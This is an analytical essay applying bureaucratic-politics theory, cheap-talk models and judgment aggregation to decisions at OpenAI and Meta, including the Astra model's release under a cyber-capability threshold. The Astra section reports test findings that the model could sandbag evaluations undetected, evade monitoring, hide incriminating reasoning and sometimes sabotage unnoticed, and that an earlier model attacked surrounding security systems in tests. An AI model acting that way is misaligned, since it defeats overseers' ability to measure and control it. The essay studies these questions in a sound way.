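David Welch (1992), whom Rhodes quotes, stated the theory more carefully. In his version, officials may each behave rationally, but the net effect of their competition is to push the government away from the course a single rational decision-maker would have chosen. To test this, a researcher has to work out what that course would have been, which is often what the officials were arguing about.

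Ideas and interests are also harder to separate than Rhodes's conclusion suggests, because an idea has more influence when someone's job is to promote it. In *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, Drezner (2000) studied "missionary" institutions, which are agencies built around an idea. He suggested that they face a trade-off between surviving and thriving, and that insulation from other agencies helps them survive. If so, the ideas that shape a government's decisions may depend partly on which agencies won earlier bureaucratic fights.

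### What would count for or against the theory

The critics' arguments rule out some evidence that seems to show factional influence. People may argue heatedly because they hold different beliefs about the facts, and an erratic decision may come from a rational strategy or a fixed rule. A quiet meeting is also weak evidence that factions had no influence, since people who control the information have no need to argue. The most useful records date from before the decision, because participants who know the result may misremember what they wanted. People who change jobs are especially informative, since they keep their beliefs and experience while their official interests change.

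The observations below would help to test the theory in any organisation.

| Question | Evidence for the theory | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do positions follow jobs? | People change sides after they change jobs, and their replacements take up the old position | People keep their views when they move, and their earlier writing predicts their side better than their job does |
| Do power and skill decide outcomes? | Similar evidence leads to different decisions depending on who holds the important posts | Decisions follow the evidence whoever holds the posts |
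| Can the result be something nobody chose? | The decision differs from what every participant, including the leader, wanted beforehand, and they still dislike it afterwards | The decision is what the leader wanted from the start, or new evidence persuades the others |
| Do action channels matter? | A change in who attends or who drafts the options changes the decision, though the facts and people's opinions stay the same | The leader consults people outside the channel and decides the same way whatever the procedure |
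| Does execution differ from the decision? | Staff depart from the order in ways that suit their own unit | Staff follow the order, or depart from it only through accidents that help nobody in particular |
| Do officials shape what the leader sees? | Omissions from reports usually favour the people who wrote them | Omissions favour each side about equally often |
| Can staff prevail over an attentive leader? | Staff get their way on matters the leader follows closely and has firm views about | Staff get their way only when the leader is busy elsewhere or has no clear view |

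## Whether the theory describes AI companies

Four decisions at OpenAI and Meta are publicly documented well enough to try applying Allison's three models to them. Only one, the release of OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026, depended on a formal safety assessment with a capability threshold. The others were about who would run OpenAI, whether ChatGPT should write erotica, and what Meta's chatbots could discuss with children. They show how these companies handle internal disagreement, but a model that explains the removal of a chief executive may not explain how a committee interprets a test result.

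| Decision | Rational actor | Organisational routine | Governmental politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's removal, 2023 | The board removes him because the company will do better without him, and reverses itself only if it learns something new about him | The board follows its procedure and staff carry on under an interim chief | The side with more power wins, whatever the formal rules, and people's jobs predict their side |
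| Adult mode, 2025–26 | OpenAI goes ahead while the expected gains exceed the risks, and stops if its estimates change | The feature depends on what existing training methods and age checks can do | The feature survives as long as its backers are stronger than its opponents |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2024–25 | The rules reflect one consistent view of how much risk is worth taking for growth | Several departments approve a long document, and bad rules slip through | Safety staff and the chatbot team want different rules, and the chief executive's support decides between them |
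| Astra, 2026 | OpenAI delays until the risk is low enough for it to accept | Staff apply the Preparedness Framework step by step, including the halt | The terms of release are a compromise between people who want a launch and people who want a delay |

Anyone who writes such predictions after the event can tailor them to the outcome, so a clearly wrong prediction is more informative here than one that fits well.

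### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts that he returned five days later after employees protested. Sutskever, then a director and chief scientist, testified in 2026 that he had spent at least a year thinking about removing Altman and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". Reuters reported that, at the board's request, Sutskever had collected evidence of Altman's dishonesty.

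Toner dates the final break to October 2023, after she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, which was already discussing whether to fire him. If she is right, each side was trying to remove the other from the group that would decide. At the trial, Altman refused to concede that he had lost his job for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice reported.

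By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three directors still holding out resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever both signed. Employees also had money at stake, because they were selling shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and the buyers had not yet paid. A venture capital firm is understood to have helped draft the letter, according to Fortune's report on the sale (2023).

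Both sides were looking for allies. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. The remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which it would take over OpenAI's leadership. According to OpenAI's summary of the review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board had thought the dismissal would ease management problems and had not anticipated that it would destabilise the company.

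The governmental-politics model fits these five days much better than the other two. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but could not hold the company together without him, and employees with no formal say made them back down. Fortune reported that WilmerHale concluded the board had "broad discretion" to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", so the rules allowed either result. A company acting as one person might also have changed its mind, but the directors had mainly learned how little support they had, rather than anything new about Altman's honesty. Routine explains least, since hardly any company has a practised procedure for when nearly all its staff threaten to leave.

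However, the theory's claim that people's jobs explain their stances fits Sutskever and Murati poorly. Sutskever voted to remove Altman on Friday, had signed the letter against the board by Monday and later voted to reinstate him, all while holding the same job. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another. Yet she wanted him to stay, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Fear for the company seems to explain their final stances better than their jobs do.

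### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, and OpenAI had introduced a council of outside advisers on wellbeing and AI hours earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, then moved the planned launch to the first quarter of 2026.

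The council had eight members, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They discussed the plan with the company in January, and all of them opposed it. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. But OpenAI's chief executive had already announced the plan, and the company had told the members that it meant to go ahead, so their advice came after the decision.

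Staff also had worries, including compulsive use and a drift towards extreme content. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of checking identity documents, and at times the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so a 12% error rate across all of them would have let in about 12 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), a later account based on Financial Times reporting, gives the error rate as about 10%.

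Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, had told colleagues that she opposed the feature. OpenAI fired her around the start of 2026, after a leave of absence. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false". It also said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, as Futurism reported from the Journal. A chief executive who can choose his advisers can also get rid of an opponent, as Krasner argued about presidents. But the only public evidence that Beiermeister was fired for her opposition is that she objected and then lost her job. Many other people at OpenAI had objected, and a company would have to investigate such an accusation whatever her views on erotica.

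Despite her dismissal, OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely in early March, saying that other products came first and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it and would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats before making a decision. Engineers had struggled to get explicit material from models that OpenAI had trained to avoid it. When they added sexual content to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

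Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web infers that this may have been the decisive objection. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just listed the lawsuits for investors among the main risks to its business.

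Taken alone, the decision to stop looks like the choice of a rational actor. The feature did not work well, the likely revenue was small and the legal danger was growing, so a sensible person in sole charge of the company would probably have stopped too. Routine helps explain why the work was so hard, since OpenAI had spent years getting good at making models refuse. Politics is most useful for explaining the beginning, when Altman's public promise put the burden on everyone who wanted to say no. It may also explain why eight advisers had no visible effect in January while the project stopped in March after investors raised doubts, although the technical problems came to light over the same months. If OpenAI fixed its age checks and the feature still did not return, the political explanation would be stronger.

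### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

The Meta evidence comes mainly from emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. These documents became public in January 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them. Meta released its companion chatbots in early 2024. In January of that year, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults have romantic exchanges with characters presented as under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block this.

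The filing contains no messages written by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, so his views appear only as others reported them. In February 2024 an employee relayed that he wanted to stop such exchanges and keep sexually explicit conversation away from at least younger teenagers. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a public message about choice and non-censorship. In March two employees discussed his rejection of parental controls. One wrote that they had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, wrote that the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise.

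Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that younger users not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults not be able to create underage characters for romance. The February message supports that second claim. Safety staff therefore seem to have won one demand, at least in principle, and lost on parental controls.

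Of the four, this one best fits the claim that people's positions follow from their jobs. The people responsible for child safety asked for tighter rules, and the people building the chatbots resisted. The phrase "Mark decision" also shows how a manager can win an argument by invoking the chief executive, since colleagues lower down cannot easily check what the chief executive decided or how firmly. But if Zuckerberg did decide it, he was giving an order, and Krasner's view of a leader in control fits better than Allison's view of bargaining. Without Zuckerberg's own words, we cannot tell from the documents whether he did.

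Meta's written rules are harder to explain. In August 2025, Global News carried a Reuters investigation, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which described an internal document of more than 200 pages that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. Meta confirmed it was genuine and removed the passages after the reporters asked about them, calling them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies".

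Meta in effect blames a failure of routine. In a document that long, each department may have checked its own part and assumed that someone else had read the rest. But many people with relevant expertise approved the rules, and some of their colleagues had argued about romantic chatbots in 2024, so a simple slip is hard to believe. However, no published message connects the February meeting to the rules. The rational-actor model does not easily explain why Meta banned sexualised role play in one policy and allowed something close to it in another. It better explains what Meta did under scrutiny, including removing all teenage access to AI companions a week before the messages came out.

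New Mexico later won a $375 million penalty and $567 million for remedies from Meta, $942 million in total. But *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing by the winning side, the New Mexico Department of Justice, covers recommendation systems, age verification and addictive design without mentioning chatbots. The judgment is therefore little help in deciding who was right about chatbots.

### Astra, from warning to release

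On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its Astra model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a single broad instruction. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported three days after the announcement that OpenAI still intended to release the model eventually. Any dispute was therefore about the timing and terms of release.

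| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out the Critical level | OpenAI pauses Astra activities that do not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Some training and testing continues, many other tasks are on hold, and so is the largest planned training run |
| 28 August | No new finding announced | The large run restarts |
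| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and the safeguards are sufficient for release | Some smaller experimental runs remain on hold |
| 3 September | Same finding | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, with limited access to its strongest cyber capabilities |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped parts of Astra's development but never reported stopping all of it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also softened the rule, reporting that the company would "slow down development" and that the framework required this.

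Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends partly on when the rule took effect. On one reading, it applied from 7 August, because a company that cannot rule out a danger should act as if the danger is real. OpenAI then had to either halt work completely or have its protections specified that day. The framework allows work to resume once the company has specified the protections, even if it has not finished installing them, so OpenAI could reply that the stricter controls it announced were the specification. But the framework's examples of safeguards cover only the High level, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard to compare the controls with.

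If the rule instead applied only from 1 September, when OpenAI determined that Astra had reached the threshold, the halt never had any effect, because OpenAI announced in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release. A company could always avoid a halt this way, by leaving the capability finding provisional until the safeguards were ready. Nothing published shows that OpenAI did this on purpose, and its staff were running further tests in those weeks. On the public evidence, OpenAI followed the rule's purpose fairly well but its wording poorly.

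It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. On 18 August OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. On 1 September it wrote that the pause had come after the breach, which it had disclosed in July. Some or all of the pause may therefore have come before the company had any finding about the threshold, and the breach may have done more to slow training than the written policy did.

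There was a substantial case for releasing Astra. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also set up tests in which each model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. The post does not give the scores at which OpenAI would have held Astra back.

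But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Monitoring had therefore become less reliable while the model had become more dangerous. Careful readers of these results could have disagreed about whether the residual risk was acceptable.

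Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of its staff disagreed. The company did not mention the SAG in any of its four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, so readers cannot tell what the group recommended. One cautious person who wanted both revenue and security might have designed the limited cyber access, although it looks like a bargain between a product faction and a safety faction. OpenAI did want the revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of cyber defence as a critical source of income and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer.

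The rational-actor model fits Astra best, partly because the records that would test the political model are private. Routine explains why staff examined each paused task separately, let it resume when it met the new security requirements, and moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. But a company that only followed its routine would have stopped development altogether.

### How a company differs from a government

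The officials Allison described had their own budgets, legal duties and allies in Congress. An AI company's chief executive usually has subordinates with less power. Altman can decide without the SAG, and he publicly committed the company to adult mode before his staff knew. Krasner's objection therefore applies more strongly to AI companies than it did to the US government, and much of what looks like bargaining may be competition for the chief executive's attention. Outside allies still matter. Investors questioned adult mode, and in 2023 Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI staff at a new subsidiary, which made employees' threat to leave credible.

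People also choose AI companies partly because of what they already believe, which makes it harder to test whether they change sides when they change jobs. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that its mission to benefit humanity had attracted her. At the end of 2024 the company told her it would dissolve her team, which worked on preparing for AGI, and offered its members the chance to find other jobs there. She saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left. If most people in her position leave, few stay and take a new job that might change their views.

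Equity gives people in rival teams a shared interest that civil servants lack. A safety researcher and a salesperson who both own shares gain from a successful launch and lose from a scandal. This should soften disputes between teams. It probably also helped produce the near-unanimous letter of 2023, although many signers may have cared more about their colleagues or their work. But people who own shares can still oppose the company's leader. Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, and he had still voted to remove the chief executive who had led the company as it grew.

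The threat of departure gives AI company staff a kind of power that Allison's officials lacked. An American admiral who loses an argument cannot take his fleet to another country, but an AI researcher can join a competitor within weeks and take most of their knowledge along. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Heidecke, the head of safety systems. But people who leave lose their say over the next release, so the threat gives the most influence to those who stay.

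Another difficulty is that only a few people lead an AI company. OpenAI had four directors after it removed Altman, and when Sutskever changed his mind, three were left to defend the decision. In a group that small, a friendship or a few stressful days can matter more than anyone's job. Rhodes could compare about ten naval chiefs, but an AI company may have had only one chief executive, so the theory may be true of that company and still be almost impossible to test there.

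The theory needs changes before it fits AI companies. The cases support its claims about power and about who takes part at what stage. They give mixed support to the idea that people's jobs determine the positions they take, and they contain little direct evidence of bargaining over a safety assessment. A more accurate description is that the chief executive usually gets what he wants, staff compete to influence him, and he occasionally reverses course when employees or investors threaten to withdraw something he needs.

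### Rival explanations

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, investors and customers who never fully agree on its goals. The company keeps them together by giving each group enough to stay, and by pursuing conflicting goals at different times instead of resolving the conflict. This fits the adult mode dispute at least as well as Allison's theory, because investors and outside advisers were involved and OpenAI pursued growth in October and caution in March. Spare money also makes conflict easier to avoid. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored, and a rich company can pay for this without making product and safety teams fight over it. If Cyert and March are right, disputes should get worse when money or computing power runs short.

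Diane Vaughan offered a less political explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven crew. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but because each shuttle returned safely, they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and it can happen without factions or bad intent. Astra's less readable reasoning could be an early step in the same process, if OpenAI accepts a little less visibility with each model and nothing goes wrong. But one release cannot establish a gradual change, and OpenAI wrote that it took the trend seriously. Its response to the Hugging Face breach is also evidence against Vaughan's explanation, since it tightened security at considerable cost. The explanation would gain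 support if later assessments stopped discussing the loss of visibility as a problem.

Perhaps most people involved thought that release was right. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was more dangerous than Sol in the hands of an attacker, but it was harder to misuse and much less likely to break rules on its own. A safety researcher could reasonably want customers to move from Sol to Astra. Others may have thought that defenders needed Astra before attackers built something similar. In September, outsiders saw a quick release and no public protest about the decision, which is what they would see if the staff agreed, or if objectors had lost and kept quiet. Agreement is the simplest explanation, so anyone who claims that factions decided the matter should have evidence that some people wanted a different outcome.

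### Who leaves a record

People who have left a company are freer to talk about it and often have more reason to. Much of what outsiders know about Altman's removal comes from Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever, all of whom have left OpenAI. Colleagues who thought the process worked well have little reason to give long interviews, and people rarely write memos about uneventful meetings.

The four cases here can show that factional struggle happens at AI companies but not how often, because each case became well known through conflict, an incident or a lawsuit. Suppose a company makes 40 go/no-go decisions in two years and its staff broadly agree on 36 of them. If reporters hear about three of the four disputes and none of the other decisions, every case an outsider can study will be a dispute, even though staff broadly agreed on 90% of the decisions.

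Lawsuits produce better documents than interviews do, but lawyers choose those documents to win the case. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, rather than to explain how OpenAI approves models. Meta told the New Mexico court that handing over its chatbot records was "entirely infeasible" in the time available, but it lost that argument in November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). If Meta had won, the public might never have seen the messages about parental controls. OpenAI and Anthropic may have similar messages that no court has ordered them to produce.

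The record can also leave out conflict. An employee who lost an argument over a release and hopes to win the next one has good reasons to say nothing. Company statements are little help, since companies write them after the decision to justify it. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that the SAG receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. These documents would be better evidence and might show whether anyone on the SAG opposed the release of Astra, but OpenAI does not appear to have published them.

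## Why an assessment may contain no single recommendation

A safety assessment can run to many pages without telling executives what to do. Even if OpenAI published everything the SAG wrote about Astra, readers might not find a plain yes or no in it. There are several possible causes besides the deadlock between factions that outsiders may suspect, and most of them can arise among people who all want the same thing.

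An assessment can leave an executive without a clear answer for three reasons, which are easy to confuse. The evidence may not settle how dangerous the model is. The authors may disagree, even if each feels sure. Or they may not have written down what the executive should do. Any of these can occur without the others, as the invented assessments below show.

| Text of the assessment | Is the finding uncertain? | Do the authors disagree? | Is there one recommendation? |
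|---|---|---|---|
| "The model may have reached the threshold. We all recommend a retest before release." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The model is below the threshold. Two of us would release it and one would not." | No | Yes | No |
| "The model has reached the threshold. What to do about this is for the chief executive." | No | No | No |

The remedy depends on why the assessment lacks a single recommendation. Better tests may settle an uncertain finding, but they won't resolve a disagreement between two reviewers who both see a 2% chance of serious misuse and differ on whether that is too high. If the reviewers have given no advice, the executive can ask for some, although the answer may depend on who is in the room.

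### Advice from someone with a stake in the outcome

An executive who knows that an adviser leans towards caution will discount what the adviser says. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an adviser can still convey. In their model, a well-informed adviser sends a message to someone whose decision affects them both. If the two want somewhat different things, the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

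Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a simple version. Applied to a safety assessment, it starts with a risk between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The adviser knows the risk and the executive does not. The executive chooses a level of caution, which he wants to equal the risk, while the adviser wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the level he chooses and the level they wanted, so one large miss is worse than several small ones:

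Executive's loss = (caution − risk)²

Adviser's loss = (caution − risk − 0.1)²

An adviser who wants more caution than the executive does can't credibly report an exact risk estimate. If the executive believed whatever figure he heard, an adviser who saw a risk of 0.4 would report 0.5 and get exactly the caution she wanted. He would learn to subtract 0.1, so she would start reporting 0.6, and he would learn to subtract 0.2. She would have a reason to inflate her figure further each time he adjusted, so he could never take it at face value.

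Vaguer words can work. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", and both of them understand that the dividing line is at some risk *x*. On hearing "low", the executive knows that the risk is between 0 and *x*, so he chooses the middle of that range, *x*/2. On hearing "high", he chooses (1 + *x*)/2. The line holds only if an adviser who sees a risk of exactly *x* doesn't mind which word she uses. The caution she wants, *x* + 0.1, must then be halfway between his two responses:

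*x* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*x*)/4, which gives *x* = 0.3

"Low" therefore means a risk below 0.3, and the executive responds with caution of 0.15. "High" means a risk above 0.3, and he responds with caution of 0.65. An adviser who sees a risk of 0.2 wants caution of 0.3. She tells the truth because the two responses are so far apart that saying "high" would get her 0.65, which is much further from what she wants than 0.15 is.

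She cannot add a credible "medium". By the same reasoning, each range must be wider than the one below it by 0.4, which is four times the gap between the two people's aims. Three ranges would have widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2 and do not fit between 0 and 1. Dean (2017) derives the general rule in *Cheap Talk*, using a mirror image of this example. *n* messages are possible only if 2*n*(*n* − 1) times the gap is less than 1. A gap of 0.05 allows three messages and a gap of 0.01 allows seven. At a gap of 0.25 or more, only one message is possible, so the executive learns nothing and always chooses 0.5.

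The mistrust leaves both people worse off. The executive's average loss is 0.083 with no advice, 0.031 with two words and zero if the adviser always tells him the exact risk. Full honesty would also cut the adviser's own average loss from 0.041 with two words to 0.01, so she would promise to be exact if she could bind herself to it. The executive would also do better letting her decide than relying on her two words, since she would overshoot by only 0.1 and his average loss would be about 0.01. But few chief executives would hand over a launch decision for that reason, and the result depends on the gap being small.

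The range for "low" is less than half as wide as the range for "high", so the cautious adviser gives more precise information when she reports that a model is fairly safe. For a product manager who wants 0.1 less caution than the executive, the dividing line moves to 0.7, and he gives more precise information when he admits that the risk is high. An executive with limited time might therefore listen most closely to people who speak against their own leanings.

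A release decision often leaves less room for compromise than a choice about how cautious to be. If an adviser wants a delay however small the risk, the executive learns nothing from her recommendation to delay, because she would have made it anyway. But she may still be credible on other questions. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. He cannot credibly praise both, but he can credibly say which is better, and this raises his chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an executive might believe an adviser who always wants a delay when she says that a model's cyber risks are worse than its biological ones. The executive would then have a credible ranking of the risks but no credible advice on release. Wolitzky doubts that such honesty is robust, since even a slight private preference for one answer could determine what the adviser says.

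All this rests on strong assumptions:

- There is one adviser, who knows the risk exactly.
- The executive knows which way she leans and by how much.
- She pays no price for lying, and he cannot check what she says.
- They do this once, so neither has a reputation to protect.
- He cannot commit in advance to how he will respond.

Few of these assumptions hold fully at an AI company. Testers can show an executive their logs, and they have to face the same executive again at the next release. A capability threshold is a partial commitment to respond to a result in a certain way. The executive may also be able to compare several advisers. Wolitzky's notes cover cases in which two advisers both know the truth, and the decision-maker can learn all of it by responding to any mismatch between their reports in a way that both would hate.

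People in experiments are also more honest than the theory predicts. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reports an experiment in which 74 people, mostly undergraduates, played a version of the game for money. A sender saw a hidden number from −100 to 100 and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver wanted to match the hidden number, while the sender wanted a choice 40 or 80 points above it. These gaps equal 0.2 and 0.4 on the scale used above, and in theory the receiver should ignore every message when the gap is 0.4.

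Receivers chose numbers closer to the truth when the gap was smaller, as the theory predicts. But they learned more than it predicts, because senders tended to exaggerate by adding something to the true number. Minozzi and Woon suspected that earlier experiments had encouraged this by making people send numbers, so they let some senders write freely. The correlation between the hidden number and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numbers, so writing freely moved people further from the theory. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2005) had already reported that receivers rely on messages more than they should.

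The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than the exact cut-offs. A wide gap in aims probably makes advice vaguer and less believable, but an adviser at a gap of 0.25 would still be of some use. The students were also playing for only about $21 each, and people with a product or a career at stake may be more calculating.

This cause depends more on conflicting aims than the others discussed here, but it does not require a faction. One adviser with her own view of how cautious to be is enough. Joining a faction may make her problem worse, because an executive who has watched her campaign for a delay will assume she favors more caution than she does.

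### Majorities that contradict each other

A committee can fail to reach a coherent recommendation even if every member is honest, consistent and indifferent to who wins. Suppose three reviewers agree that release is acceptable only if the tests are reliable and the safeguards are adequate. They vote as follows.

| Reviewer | Are the tests reliable? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Is release acceptable? |
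|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the reviewers think the tests are reliable, most think the safeguards are adequate, and all agree that release is acceptable if both are true. Yet most oppose release, so the majority's views contradict each other even though no individual reviewer's do.

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates the problem with three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The judges split in the same pattern as the reviewers. If they vote directly on liability, he is not liable, but if they vote on the two underlying questions and derive the verdict from the results, he is.

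More conditions can make the problem worse. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They will agree only if they think the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Each condition therefore has majority support, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If an AI company's reviewers added a third condition for release, such as secure model weights, their majority views could imply that the model should be released even though none of them supported releasing it.

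Changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it meets three requirements that seem fair. The procedure must accept any consistent set of views from each member, give every member equal weight, and settle every question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone. When its votes conflict, a committee must follow the vote on release and leave the contradiction in place, follow the votes on the conditions for release and overrule most of its members, or reject a condition that most of them accept.

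How often this happens depends on which combinations of views the reviewers hold. If every combination of answers to the first two questions were equally likely for each reviewer, a three-person committee would contradict itself in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9%. Real reviewers discuss the evidence and influence each other, so the true figure could be quite different. But the problem matters most when views are divided, which is when an executive most needs advice.

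Committees can also reach a contradiction gradually. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. An AI company's staff may approve a set of tests in the spring and a set of safeguards in the summer. When they discuss release, these earlier decisions seem to have settled the matter, although most of the staff may think releasing the model is unwise. OpenAI's process, in which the SAG receives separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, could produce this pattern.

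A drafter who notices the contradiction may leave out the conclusion and report only the majority views on the two conditions. Such a report is accurate but seriously misleading, because an executive who reads that most reviewers trusted the tests and most thought the safeguards adequate will naturally assume that most favoured release.

All of this can happen without factions, but a faction could exploit it. A chair who knew how the three reviewers would vote could get either result by choosing whether they vote on the conditions or on the release itself.

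Reviewers can avoid the contradiction by giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, which List and Pettit treat as a separate problem. Suppose each "yes" in the table means 90% confidence, each "no" means 10%, and the two conditions are independent. The first reviewer then gives an 81% chance that both hold, and the others give 9% each. The average is 33%, which is consistent with an average of about 63% for each condition alone. But the executive now has a number instead of a recommendation, and somebody still has to decide whether 33% is high enough.

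### When tests cannot rule out a danger

A test may show neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe. Suppose testers let a model attack a well-defended network 60 times, and every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that the model succeeds less than about 5% of the time. This doesn't show that the model is safe, because a real attacker could try many more times. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would have a 63% chance of getting in at least once in 1,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

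Many tests also provide better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. A model that fails a written exam on laboratory technique probably can't guide an amateur through a difficult experiment, but a model that passes may not be able to either, because answering questions is easier than fixing an experiment that has gone wrong. As models improve and pass more of these exams, the results become less conclusive, and staff may write "we cannot rule it out" more often even if they are no more cautious than before. OpenAI drew this kind of conclusion in its first announcement about Astra.

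OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. If a model can do this, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. Testers who take this seriously may find that no score, high or low, lets them rule out the danger.

A finding that tests "cannot rule out" a danger does not tell an executive what to do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as a delay, and that a delay would prevent that harm entirely. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. A tester who can't rule out the danger might put that chance at 2%, which would favor release, or at 60%, which would favor waiting. People who disagree about the decision can also describe the same result accurately in different ways. Someone who wants a delay can write that the tests did not rule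 out a dangerous ability, and someone who wants a launch can write that the tests did not demonstrate one.

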